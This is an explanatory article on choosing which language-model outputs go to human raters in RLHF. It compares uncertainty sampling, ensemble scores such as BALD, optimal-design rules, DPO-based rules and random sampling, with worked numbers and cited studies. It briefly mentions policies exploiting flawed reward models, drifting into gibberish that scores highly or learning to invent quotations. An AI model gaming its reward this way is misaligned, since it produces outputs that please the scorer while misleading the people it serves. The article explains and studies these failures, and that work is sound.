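# Choosing which model outputs to send to human raters: uncertainty versus representative sampling

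## Why only some outputs are rated, and how they are chosen

Developers train large language models partly on human judgements. Raters read a model's outputs and mark the better ones, and a training procedure then changes the model to write more of what they preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model can write responses far faster than people can read them, so someone has to choose which responses the raters see.

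Developers make that decision with a selection rule, a procedure that picks items for rating from a pool of unrated outputs. Under uncertainty sampling, the rule picks the items on which the current model's prediction is least certain. Under representative sampling, it picks items so that the rated set has the same make-up as the pool. Diversity-based sampling is similar, but picks items that differ from one another so that the rated set covers the pool. David Lewis and William Gale proposed uncertainty sampling for text classifiers in 1994. By the time Burr Settles surveyed the field in 2009, it was called active learning and had many competing rules.

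### One turn of the loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop for training a model to summarise Reddit posts. The loop starts with the policy, the language model being trained, which had already learned from human-written summaries. For each post, the researchers gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the post's own author. They paired the summaries and sent them to raters in batches. Two responses to the same prompt, shown side by side, form a preference pair, and the rater's judgment is the label.

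The team then trained a reward model on the labels. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and training adjusts it until the numbers predict which response raters choose. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to change the policy so that its summaries received higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, a policy can drift into gibberish that the reward model scores highly. The improved policy writes new summaries, and the process can start again. In practice, Stiennon and colleagues changed their procedures as they went along, and retrained on all the labels they had accumulated.

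Some developers leave out the reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), training raises the policy's probability of writing the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the policy's own probabilities then serve as the reward. DPO still needs labelled pairs, so developers must still choose which pairs to label.

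### From labels to rewards

Both methods usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has reward a and response B has reward b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. If a = 1.8 and b = 0.8, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. Rewards of 11.8 and 10.8 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

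Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The size of the gradient on the reward difference equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome, so it is 0.27 if the rater picks A and 0.73 if the rater picks B. A label that confirms a near-certain prediction therefore changes the model very little. Selection rules are useful because labels cost about the same but differ greatly in how much they improve the model. Liu and colleagues treat selection as an experimental design problem, in which they choose both the comparisons and the raters to learn the most about the reward model on a limited budget.

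### What labels cost

Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons would take over four years of full-time work. They assume that each comparison takes five minutes, for a total of about 8,300 hours, and that a working year is 2,080 hours (40 hours a week for 52 weeks).

Five minutes per comparison is a guess, but a reasonable one. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimates, from timing its raters, that reading a passage took 2.5 minutes and each comparison took another 1.5. When raters made three comparisons on the same passage, the average fell to about 2.3 minutes per comparison, including reading. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take one rater a little under two working years. Longer outputs take longer to compare. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of models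 on professional tasks, reports that experts needed over an hour for each comparison of finished work products. Those comparisons were for evaluation, and nobody has to buy 100,000 of them for training, but at an hour each that many would take about 48 working years.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored facts about their users, paid raters $14 an hour. At five minutes per label, that is roughly $1.17 each, or $117,000 for 100,000 labels, before platform fees or quality checks. Many projects also collect more than one rating per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, required three to five independent raters for every sample, which multiplies the cost by three to five.

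### How far raters agree

The extra opinions are needed because a single label is unreliable. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) gives 60% to 75% as the typical rate of agreement between raters, citing work from 2019 to 2024. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%. Close supervision helps somewhat. Stiennon and colleagues carefully trained their raters, who then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Newer figures are within or slightly above the 60% to 75% range. The experts in GDPval agreed on 71% of comparisons, and *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, measured nearly 80% agreement among human raters on a sample of 300 prompts.

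The Bradley-Terry model can be used to convert these percentages into the share of individual votes that the more popular response wins. If each of two raters independently has a 73% chance of preferring A, they agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. If we assume for simplicity that all pairs are equally hard, agreement of 60% to 75% means that the more popular response wins between 72% and 85% of votes. Even a perfect reward model could not predict individual labels more accurately than this.

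Raters may disagree with each other partly because each rater is inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They made the same choice in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when their original preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. The sample is tiny, but people agreed with themselves about as often as raters elsewhere agree with each other.

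Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels reflect no preference, only the fact that raters had to give an answer. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a verdict can depend on which raters are included, though it doesn't prove that the new verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response do rest on stable preferences.

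### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can give output A a 50% chance of being preferred to output B for two unrelated reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as labels arrive. For example, if all the model's labels are for summaries of Reddit posts, it has no basis for choosing between two summaries of a court judgment. A few hundred labels on court judgments would provide that basis.

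Now suppose the pair is two accurate summaries of a Reddit post, one brief and one full, and half of all raters prefer each. Then 50% is the right answer, and collecting a thousand more labels would give a more exact estimate of the split but wouldn't change it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels.

Aleatoric uncertainty is common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs with four labels each, and found that raters favoured opposite responses on about 39% of pairs. The 39% does not include pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none. Collecting labels for pairs on which raters disagree can waste money. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart.

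Someone choosing what to label therefore can't tell from a predicted 50% alone whether the model lacks data or raters are evenly split. The standard remedy is to train an ensemble of several models for the same task. Their predictions should differ if data are lacking, but should all be near 50% if raters are evenly split. Gleave and Irving estimate epistemic uncertainty this way, from the variance of the models' predictions.

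### Fixed pools and on-policy pools

Outputs can be selected from two kinds of pool, and experiments on the two are hard to compare. A fixed pool is complete before selection begins. Gleave and Irving took 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already compared, hid the labels, and used each selection rule to choose 4,096 pairs whose labels would be revealed. For each choice, they drew 16 pairs at random and picked the one the rule scored as most informative. Such an experiment uses real human labels and costs little to repeat. But the rule can select only pairs already in the pool, and Gleave and Irving warn that their setup may therefore understate how well active selection can work.

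An on-policy pool consists of outputs that the current policy generates during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. At each step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, and the responses to the same prompt form candidate pairs. The selection rule picks a fixed number of pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO updates the policy, which then generates the next pool. The pairs chosen for labeling at one step therefore affect which outputs are available at the next, unlike in a fixed pool.

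These experiments used a judge model, which supplies labels or scores in place of human raters. The responses were newly generated, so no human ratings of them existed, and paying people to rate them during every run would bring back the cost that selection is meant to avoid. Melo and colleagues used a fixed pool so that they could work with real human feedback. Experiments with on-policy pools are therefore closer to how developers train models than experiments with fixed pools are, but they are weaker evidence of how people judge. Much practice falls in between. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, sent raters a mixture of summaries from current and earlier models and summaries written by people.

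### An accurate reward model or a better policy

Experimenters also differ in what they want the labels for. Melo and colleagues looked for the selection rule that needs the fewest labels to produce an accurate model of human preferences, and left the effect on a policy to future work. Oh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the original model, and whether training lowered the policy's scores on general benchmarks.

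These aims can require different labels. If the policy writes a certain kind of clumsy response only once in 100,000 attempts, a label comparing two such responses helps a reward model that must score text from any source, but barely helps the policy. A reward model can also be accurate on recorded comparisons and still score a policy's outputs wrongly, because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards outputs unlike any in those comparisons.

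Two selection rules can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. The active rule that Oh and colleagues tested first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then keeps the pairs from those prompts with the widest gap in implied reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wide gap means a confident prediction of which response will be preferred, so a rule that selected for uncertain verdicts would rank those pairs last.

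### Random choice as the baseline

Uniform random sampling, the simplest form of representative sampling, gives every item in the pool the same probability of being sent to a rater. It doesn't require a reward model, an ensemble or a measure of text similarity, and on average the rated set has the same composition as the pool.

This last property is easy to lose without noticing. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and selected the 15 in which stored memories had changed the response most. Under the study's ordinary instructions, participants preferred the response written without memories in 41.9% of comparisons and the one written with them in 38.7%. These figures apply only to the screened pairs. A random 15 would have given an estimate of preferences across everything the participants ask, though many of those pairs might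 have differed too little to be worth rating.

A selection rule is worth using only if it gives better results than random choice with the same number of labels, or equal results with fewer. If a rule needed 67,000 labels to match the result of 100,000 random ones, it would save about sixteen months of full-time work at five minutes a label. The computing time spent scoring the pool counts against that saving. Because one random draw can turn out better than another, Gleave and Irving ran each rule with five random seeds and reported confidence intervals.

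## How uncertainty sampling scores an output

An uncertainty rule scores every pair in the pool and sends the highest-scoring pairs to raters. The simplest scores depend only on p, the current model's estimated probability that a rater will prefer response A to response B.

### Scores from a single prediction

Least confidence is one minus the probability of the likelier verdict. Margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts, |2p − 1|, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy measures in bits how unpredictable the verdict is:

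H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, the same as for a coin toss, and 0.14 bits at p = 0.98.

When raters choose between two responses, these scores all rank the pool in the same order, because each depends only on the distance between p and 0.5. For example, a pair with p = 0.6 ranks above a pair with p = 0.3 on least confidence (0.4 against 0.3), on margin (0.2 against 0.4) and on entropy (0.97 bits against 0.88).

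The scores can disagree if raters may also declare a tie. Suppose the model gives A 50%, B 50% and a tie 0% on one pair, and A 40%, B 30% and a tie 30% on another. Margin, which compares the two most likely verdicts, ranks the first pair as more uncertain, while least confidence and entropy rank the second higher. Most preference data for language models come from two-way choices, so using entropy instead of margin usually doesn't change which pairs are sent to raters.

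Under the Bradley-Terry model, uncertainty sampling means picking the pairs with the smallest gap in predicted reward. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses this form as a baseline.

### Scores from an ensemble

A model may predict 50% because it lacks data or because raters are evenly split, and an ensemble helps to distinguish the two cases. Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, picks the items on which several models disagree. In its simplest form, each model votes for the response it favours, and the method picks the pairs with the most evenly split votes. But vote counts ignore how far apart the predictions are, so four models that predict 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 count as evenly split although they almost agree.

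Gleave and Irving used the variance of the members' predictions, which avoids this problem. Variance is the average squared distance between each prediction and the mean, so tiny disagreements add very little to it.

Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed a third score in 2011, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD:

BALD = H(mean prediction) − mean of the members' own H(p).

The entropy of an ensemble's mean prediction measures total uncertainty, both aleatoric and epistemic. The average of the members' entropies measures the aleatoric part, which would remain even if we knew which member was right. BALD subtracts this average from the total, leaving the epistemic part. If the members are equally plausible, BALD is the expected number of bits of information a label provides about which member is right.

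The table applies these scores to three pairs and an ensemble of four members.

| | Members' predictions | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Mean entropy of members (bits) | BALD (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Pair 3 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

If a developer can pay for only one label, entropy, margin and least confidence leave a tie between pairs 1 and 2, because the mean prediction is 0.5 for both. BALD and variance both select pair 2. So does a committee vote, because the members split two against two on pair 2 and none favours either response in pair 1. Random sampling would select each pair a third of the time.

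If the budget covers two labels, entropy selects pairs 1 and 2. BALD and variance select pair 2 but can't rank pair 1 against pair 3, because the ensemble members agree with each other on both, all giving near-even odds for pair 1 and a clear winner for pair 3. Their shared prediction may be wrong for either pair, especially if the ensemble is built from a single language model.

BALD and variance can also rank pairs differently. The variance is 0.0081 if two members predict 0.41 and two predict 0.59, and also if two predict 0.81 and two predict 0.99. But BALD is 0.024 bits in the first case and 0.078 bits in the second. A prediction of 0.81 implies losing about one comparison in five, while 0.99 implies losing one in a hundred, so a loss would be strong evidence for the less confident members.

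### An early test of ensemble variance

Paul Christiano and colleagues used a variance rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Raters watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The team trained an ensemble of reward models, each on its own random resample of the raters' choices. They then drew many candidate pairs of clips, had each model predict which clip raters would choose, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

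To test the rule, they replaced it with uniform random choice and changed nothing else. They computed the labels for these runs from each task's true score, using 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. On most tasks the variance rule helped or made little difference, but on some, agents did worse with it than with random choice. Rater error can't explain those worse results, because the computed labels contained no rater error.

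Christiano and colleagues described choosing queries by disagreement between reward models as a crude approximation. They wrote that they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer. Disagreement doesn't measure how much an answer would improve the agent.

### How much one comparison teaches

For a simple reward model, one can calculate exactly how much information a comparison carries. Let the reward be linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the embedding of prompt x and response y (the vector a model uses to represent the text), and θ is a list of weights to learn. Liu and colleagues explain that reward models commonly add a final layer of this kind to a pretrained language model. If developers train only that layer, the reward is linear in the weights being learned. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the embedding has 4,096 entries.

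For a pair of responses A and B, let z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) be the difference between their embeddings. The reward gap is θ·z, and p is the logistic function of that gap.

Let y be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. The log-likelihood of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p)z, so the derivative of the log-likelihood simplifies to

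(y − p) z.

This vector gives the direction and size of the push that one label exerts on the weights. Its average is zero when p is correct. Its average outer product with itself is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter:

I = E[(y − p)²] zzᵀ = p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

The last step holds because p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that occurs with probability p. The outer product zzᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of z. Information from independent comparisons adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated weights.

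Margin and entropy track only p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, and don't account for z. Suppose the policy writes the same summary twice, with one extra comma in the second version. The embeddings are almost equal, so z is very small and the reward gap is close to zero for any reasonable θ. Even a perfectly trained model predicts close to 50%, so margin sampling puts this pair at the top of the queue, although its label hardly changes the weights because z is so small.

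For example, suppose θ has length 2. If two quite different responses have a z of length 1 and a predicted reward gap of 2, then p = 0.88, and the information, summed over all directions, is 0.88 × 0.12 × 1² ≈ 0.105. If two near-copies have a z of length 0.05, their reward gap is at most 0.1, and the information is at most 0.25 × 0.05² ≈ 0.0006. Raters would have to judge about 170 pairs of near-copies to get as much information as they would from the one pair of different responses. Margin sampling would rank all of those near-copy pairs ahead of the more informative pair.

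The most informative pairs combine a large z with a reward gap near zero. The two responses in such a pair differ in many ways that balance out under the current estimate of θ. An ensemble can help find these pairs because its members tend to weight those differences differently. On near-copies, all members predict about 50%, as for pair 1 in the table, so BALD and variance are close to zero.

### Optimal design

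Optimal design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing informative observations. Let H be the total information from raters' comparisons so far. The standard error of the predicted reward gap for a pair is approximately √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is large if past comparisons provide little information about the direction of z.

A D-optimal rule chooses comparisons that maximise the determinant of H, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal rule minimises the largest prediction variance of any pair in the pool. Pairs of nearly identical outputs score badly under both rules because z is small.

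Zhao and Jun object that these rules use only the width of the confidence interval around a reward gap, not its location. They want to learn which response raters prefer in every pair, so they need to know whether each interval includes zero. Suppose the estimated gaps and their margins of error are 3 ± 2 for pair 4, 0.1 ± 0.2 for pair 5 and 1 ± 1.8 for pair 6. A rule based on width picks pair 4, even though that pair's interval runs from 1 to 5 and the better response is already clear. Margin sampling picks pair 5, which has the smallest estimated gap.

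Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|.

The score is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. It is −1 for pair 4, 0.1 for pair 5 and 0.8 for pair 6, so the greedy rule picks pair 6, whose interval would have to shrink the most.

Their other algorithm applies the same idea to the whole budget. It looks for the way of dividing labels among pairs that minimises

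max over pairs of √(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |θ·z|,

which is the worst ratio of standard error to true reward gap. G-optimal design has the same form without the denominator. Because standard errors fall with the square root of the number of labels, a pair with half the gap needs about four times as many.

The true θ is unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. A warm-up batch gives a first estimate of θ. In each later round, the algorithm computes the best division of labels for the unsettled pairs, collects the labels, re-estimates θ and drops the pairs whose estimated gaps exceed a threshold. The threshold halves each round.

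Zhao and Jun prove that, with any chosen level of confidence, this algorithm ends with a reward model that ranks every pair in the pool correctly. Their bound on the number of labels it needs depends on the actual reward gaps in the pool, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The leading term of the bound is close to the minimum that any equally reliable method would need when the gaps are moderate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is within a factor of about 1.2 of that minimum if no gap exceeds 2, but the factor rises to about 19 if gaps can reach 5.

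The proof has demanding conditions. Rewards must be linear in known features, labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and no pair may be exactly tied. The confidence bound also fails for data the algorithm chose based on earlier labels, so in the final step raters must rejudge every pair selected in the main rounds. That roughly doubles the cost of those rounds, which a developer trying to save money is unlikely to accept.

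The greedy rule avoids the second round of labelling but has no comparable guarantee. Zhao and Jun prove its advantage for one constructed pool of d pairs, each depending on a different weight. One pair has a small reward gap, ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A G-optimal rule spreads labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops selecting easy pairs once they are settled, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

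The greedy rule also did well on real preference data. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and trained only the final layer on embeddings from a frozen version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. With each rule, they chose labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random choice, margin sampling, a width-based rule, D-optimal design and a rule adapted from streaming data. D-optimal design started well and then levelled off, while margin sampling started slowly and ended about level with the greedy rule. This fits the greedy rule's formula, which combines the quantities those two rules use separately.

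In another test, the trained reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the picks. On average, the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at every budget, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Better accuracy on pairs may therefore only slightly improve the responses that a reward model picks.

Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm that works in rounds only on synthetic data, using a simplified version that did not collect the labels twice. They built a pool of 100 pairs in which the 40 hardest all shared one direction. Margin sampling used most of its labels on those 40, gained little information about the other directions and finished far behind every other rule. Both the pool and the measure of success, the share of pairs whose estimated gap exceeded its margin of error, favored the new algorithm.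 Still, the result shows that margin sampling can waste labels by repeatedly selecting pairs that share a direction, even when the pool contains no near-copies.

### Rules that score the training update

A developer who trains the policy directly with DPO may care less about the accuracy of a reward model than about how far a label will move the policy. In the linear model above, the update has size (1 − p)|z| if the rater picks A and p|z| if the rater picks B. A rater picks A with probability p, so the expected size is

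p(1 − p)|z| + (1 − p)p|z| = 2p(1 − p)|z|.

This score, known as expected gradient length, is higher when the verdict is uncertain but lower when the two responses are nearly identical, because |z| is then small. DPO replaces z with the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities.

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, argue that the expected size of the update is misleading. If a rater preferred a gibberish response, the update would be huge, but the rater almost certainly won't prefer it. They therefore divide the expected size by its standard deviation, much as the Sharpe ratio in finance compares an investment's average return to its volatility. One version, SHARP, treats both verdicts as equally likely, while another, W-SHARP, weights them by the policy's predictions.

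Write g for the length of the gradient difference. Under SHARP, the mean update is g/2 and the standard deviation is g|2p − 1|/2. Under W-SHARP, the mean is 2p(1 − p)g and the standard deviation is g|2p − 1|√(p(1 − p)). The ratios are therefore

SHARP = 1 / |2p − 1| and W-SHARP = 2√(p(1 − p)) / |2p − 1|.

The gradient length g cancels out, so both scores depend only on |2p − 1| and rise as it falls. They therefore rank pairs exactly as margin sampling does. Belakaria and colleagues welcome the cancellation because they don't have to compute gradients, but it also removes the factor that would have lowered the scores of near-copies. When DPO starts with a policy identical to its reference model, as it usually does, every pair begins with p = 0.5, so the scores can't distinguish between pairs in the first batch.

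The experiments are therefore best read as a test of margin sampling. Belakaria and colleagues trained three models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, on two public datasets. At each step the rule scored 384 pairs and kept 64. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's responses were better than the ones people had chosen in the original data, and on this measure both versions beat ordinary DPO by up to 5%. The two versions performed about equally well, and Belakaria and colleagues suggest that predictions from the policy may not be needed as a prior. The algebra gives a simpler explanation, which is that both versions would select the same 64 pairs if given the same policy and the same 384 pairs. The experiments did not compare either version with another active rule.

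Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, keep the gradients and discard the prediction. Their score for a pair is

√(gᵀV⁻¹g),

where g is now the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards, and V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs already selected. The formula matches the standard error in optimal design, except that V leaves out the factor p(1 − p). A pair scores highly if its gradient points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. If 100 similar pairs have already gone to raters, the next one scores about a tenth of what it would have scored after one. Lin and colleagues also update V after each pick within a batch, which discourages the rule from filling a batch with similar pairs.

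Lin and colleagues derive the score from a bound on the error in reward gaps. The proof covers wide, fully connected neural networks, and they argue that it extends to the transformers used as language models. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so they compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each one to 8,192 numbers. They must still run every candidate pair forwards and backwards through the model.

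They also scale the gradients to unit length, since response length affects gradient size. They are inconsistent about which responses unscaled gradients favour, saying short ones when they explain the method and long ones when they discuss the results. Scaling improved results on long-form questions but made little difference on Reddit summaries.

Scoring pairs with the policy's own gradients makes the selection depend on the model being trained. To test whether this is worthwhile, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained both on each of three preference sets. One of the sets gave the best result for one copy and the worst for the other. Pairs chosen as informative for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

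In the main experiment, each round produced 3,000 pairs of new responses, and each rule chose 50 pairs to be labeled. The ActiveDPO rule gave higher average rewards than random choice and two earlier active rules across three models and two tasks, although in one setting the rules finished with about the same reward. A public reward model both supplied the labels and scored the final responses, so the results show how well each policy learned that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

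An earlier rule by William Muldrew and colleagues favours pairs with a wide gap in implied reward. It did worse than random choice on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that a wide gap is useful early in training, when many confident predictions are wrong and a label can correct them. Later, most confident predictions are right, and the label only confirms what the policy has learned.

### Rules that favour high predicted reward

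The scores described so far give no extra weight to good responses. A developer who wants a better policy may prefer to collect labels for responses that might be the best available, since the policy should learn to write those. Two methods for choosing these responses come from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler plays several slot machines while learning which one pays best.

An upper confidence bound is a response's predicted reward plus a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty, and the developer picks the responses with the highest bounds. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, draws one plausible reward model at random and picks the response that this model scores highest. With an ensemble, the model drawn is one of its members. To build a pair, the developer draws members until they have produced two different top-scoring responses.

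Suppose four members score four summaries of the same post.

| Summary | Members' rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper bound (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| Detailed | 0.5, 3.0, 1.0, 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.03 | 2.78 |
| Garbled | −4, 0, −3, −1 | −2.0 | 1.58 | −0.42 |
| Off-topic | −1, −3, 0, −4 | −2.0 | 1.58 | −0.42 |

BALD would select the garbled and off-topic summaries. Two members score the garbled summary 3 points higher, which gives it a 95% probability of being preferred, and the other two favor the off-topic summary by the same margin. Knowing which of these is worse has little use if the policy will soon stop producing either. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling would both select the detailed and short summaries. Thompson sampling does so because two members rank the short summary first and the other two rank the detailed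 one first.

Preference comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so one member may score every response 5 points higher than another does. The standard deviations in the table would then include these arbitrary shifts, and a developer would have to put all members on a common scale before computing upper confidence bounds. Thompson sampling is unaffected, since adding 5 to all of a member's rewards doesn't change which response it ranks first.

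Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues applied Thompson sampling to language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). With simulated raters, Thompson sampling was the best of the methods they tried for choosing pairs.

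## Confident errors and unanswerable comparisons

An uncertainty score depends on the current model's predictions, so it can mislead. If the model is confident but wrong, the score is low and the pair never reaches a rater. The score can also be high because raters are evenly split or the model has no way to learn the answer, in which case the label is largely wasted.

### Errors with low scores

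Suppose a pool holds 10,000 pairs of responses and raters can label 500 of them. On 200 of the pairs, the model gives one response a 98% chance of winning, but raters would prefer the other. On another 1,500, it gives each response a 40% to 60% chance. Uncertainty sampling picks all 500 pairs from those 1,500 and finds none of the 200 errors. Random sampling finds 10 of them on average. Each random draw has a 98% chance of missing the errors, so the chance that all 500 draws miss is about 0.98^500, or 0.00004.

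Ten labels are few, but each has a large effect. When a rater contradicts a prediction of 0.98, the gradient on the reward difference is 0.98, compared with 0.5 for a prediction of 0.5. A rule based on expected gradient length underestimates this effect because it weights the two possible verdicts by the model's probabilities. For p = 0.98, the expected gradient is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.04. If nine raters in ten prefer the other response, the true average is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.88, more than 20 times as large.

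Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, call confident errors "unknown unknowns". Uncertainty sampling is good at finding known unknowns, which are errors on which the model's confidence is low. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that labels photos. A person checks whether a photo shows a cat only if the model's confidence is low, so confident errors go unchecked.

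Random sampling also works poorly if the errors are rare enough. Attenberg and colleagues consider a company that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier correctly labels 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless, and would also see about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged. A random sample of 500 pages would have a 97.5% chance of containing no hateful pages that the classifier had missed.

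Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people to search for errors. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted web pages that they thought a classifier would misjudge. One classifier detected hate speech and another adult content. Each error earned a bonus of up to 50 cents, which rose with the classifier's confidence. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than harmful pages it had missed. The researchers then created a separate task for each kind of error.

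The adult-content classifier misclassified more than 25% of the pages workers submitted for it, and the hate-speech classifier misclassified 27%. Reviewers also checked a random sample spread evenly across the range of confidence scores and found errors on 16% and 9% of pages, respectively. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. In the random sample, most errors had scores near the decision threshold.

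The errors the workers found also had something in common. A new classifier trained on some of them could classify the rest fairly accurately, which would be unlikely if they were unrelated. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a classifier trained on those did poorly on the errors the workers found, so the two methods had apparently found different kinds of error.

The experiment did not test uncertainty sampling directly. The workers could search the whole web, while the reviewers had to judge the pages they were given. Attenberg and colleagues did not settle how best to use the errors for training, and they warn that giving too much weight to a model's biggest mistakes can damage the model.

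### Why good calibration doesn't rule them out

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often responses actually win. For example, across all the pairs where it gives one response a 0.98 probability of winning, that response should win 98% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual win rates across bins of similar predictions, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

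Now suppose that, in the pool of 10,000, the model predicts 0.98 on all 8,500 pairs outside the uncertain range and is wrong on the same 200. Its accuracy on these pairs is about 97.65%, which is 0.35 percentage points below its confidence. If its predictions on the remaining 1,500 pairs are perfectly calibrated, its expected calibration error is 0.85 × 0.35, or about 0.3 percentage points, which is excellent. Even a perfectly calibrated model that predicted 0.98 on the 8,500 pairs would be wrong on 170 of them.

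How much those errors matter depends on whether they are concentrated in one kind of pair. If they are scattered across the pool, they may just be unusual votes by raters, and labelling them would teach the model little. But all 200 might be pairs in which the worse summary contains an invented quotation. The model would then be wrong about every pair of that kind, and a policy trained on its rewards could learn to invent quotations. Expected calibration error is the same in both cases because it averages over all the pairs in a bin.

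Some real reward models make errors concentrated in one group of outputs. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models scored responses from particular language models higher than was justified by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses from different language models. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found a similar problem in process reward models, which estimate at each step of a solution how likely it is to end in the right answer. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when a weaker language model had written the solution. A reward model may therefore be well calibrated for one language model's outputs and overconfident about another's.

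Average calibration varies widely among recent reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured expected calibration errors of 26.7% for a general-purpose baseline and 10.6% and 5.2% for two models trained with the paper's own methods. All three models have 32 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, found calibration errors below 10% for all the methods it examined on two representative models. It also counts confident errors, which are pairs where the model favours the wrong response and the confidence intervals for the two rewards don't overlap.

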